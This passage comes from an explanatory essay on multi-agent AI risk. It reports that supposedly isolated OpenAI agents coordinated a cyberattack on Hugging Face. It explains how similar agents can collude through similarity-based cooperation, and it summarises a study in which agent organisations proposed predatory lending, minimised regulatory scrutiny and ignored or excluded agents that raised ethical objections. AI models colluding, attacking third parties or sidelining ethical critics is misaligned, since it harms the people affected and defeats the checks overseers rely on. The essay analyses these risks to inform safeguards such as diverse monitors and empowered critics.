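Copies of one model can't show what separate training achieves, because they have the same weights and so the same training. In July 2026, supposedly isolated OpenAI agents coordinated a cyberattack on the company Hugging Face. Anderson argues that when a situation leads one instance of a model to misbehave, other instances are likely to do the same, and he recommends monitors from different model families. He also reports that OpenAI believes the agents deferred to each other partly because it had trained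 them to work as sub-agents under an orchestrator. If so, the incident is more relevant to the effects of training agents to cooperate than to those of training them separately.

### Cooperation based on similarity

Similarity could also help agents with conflicting interests to cooperate. Game theorists had already shown that two players can cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma if each can read the other's source code. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) gave the agents only one number, which indicates how similar they are. They proved that this can support the same cooperative outcomes as full access to the code. In their experiments, agents trained with simple machine-learning methods learned to cooperate this way.

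The agents can follow a rule such as "cooperate if we are similar enough, and otherwise defect". Take the earlier prisoner's dilemma, which pays 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 5 for defecting alone. Two agents with this rule cooperate. If one of them switches to always defecting, it becomes less similar to its partner. Suppose the number reveals the change with probability $d$, and the partner then defects too. The agent that switched expects

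$$5(1-d)+1\times d=5-4d$$

This is less than 3 if $d$ is above one half. So a fairly unreliable measure can still make it worthwhile for agents to keep cooperating, even though each pursues only its own payoff.

This makes Yudkowsky's third premise easier to satisfy, because the systems may not need to analyse each other's code in full. If models from different developers are becoming more alike, they might also be more likely to treat each other as similar. But the agents need a reliable measure of similarity, and one based on exam mistakes might not predict whether a partner will cooperate. A planner and its critic also face different choices, so it is less clear what it would mean for their policies to be similar. A developer could make this kind of cooperation harder by giving the systems different jobs and not telling them who their partners are.

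### Aligned agents in a less ethical organisation

A group of agents can behave worse than its members would alone, even if no one has trained them as a group and they haven't secretly agreed to anything. *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study published by Anthropic, compared single agents with organisations of agents on twelve tasks. Ten were consultancy projects based on major enforcement actions by US federal agencies, and two were software projects. In each task, a business goal conflicted with an ethical one. For example, a software team might have to build a news recommender that attracted as many views as possible while limiting misinformation.

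The researchers converted the results to scores between 0 and 1. The organisations scored higher than single agents on the business goal and lower on ethics in all twelve tasks. The gap was especially large when a bank asked how to make its consumer lending more profitable. A single agent running Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.1 on business and 1.0 on ethics. It recognised that targeting the most profitable customers would be predatory lending, and proposed programmes to improve customers' finances instead. An organisation of Opus 4.1 agents scored 0.8 on business and 0.35 on ethics. It proposed finding customers in low-income areas, offering them loans with automatic refinancing, and minimising scrutiny from regulators.

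The division of work seems to explain part of the difference. In the software teams, agents solved separate pieces of the problem, and none kept track of the ethical goal for the whole system. In the consultancy, agents responsible for jobs such as web searches or financial projections concentrated on those jobs. Some agents raised ethical concerns, but others ignored their emails or excluded them from later conversations.

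An agent with a bounded role has less opportunity to pursue a secret plan, but it is also less likely to notice that the whole project is harmful. Drexler's design includes critics to catch such problems, but the consultancy's experience suggests that raising an objection isn't enough if the other agents can ignore it. Critics may need the power to stop a plan, or a direct way to reach the people in charge.

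Shen and colleagues do not claim that organisations are always less ethical. They designed the tasks so that no solution could fully achieve both goals, but some organisations found solutions with a high ethics score and a medium business score. Arranging the agents in a hierarchy, a flat structure or a hub made little difference, but the share of agents with prompts from adversarial testing mattered.

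Claude Sonnet 4 gave results similar to those of Opus 4.1, but Opus 4.5, which had been tested specifically for safety as an agent, showed much smaller gaps in ethics on the consultancy tasks. Models from other developers also showed smaller gaps, though they followed Anthropic's written principles for Claude less closely to begin with. How a developer prepares individual models may therefore affect how they behave as a group, even if they never train together.
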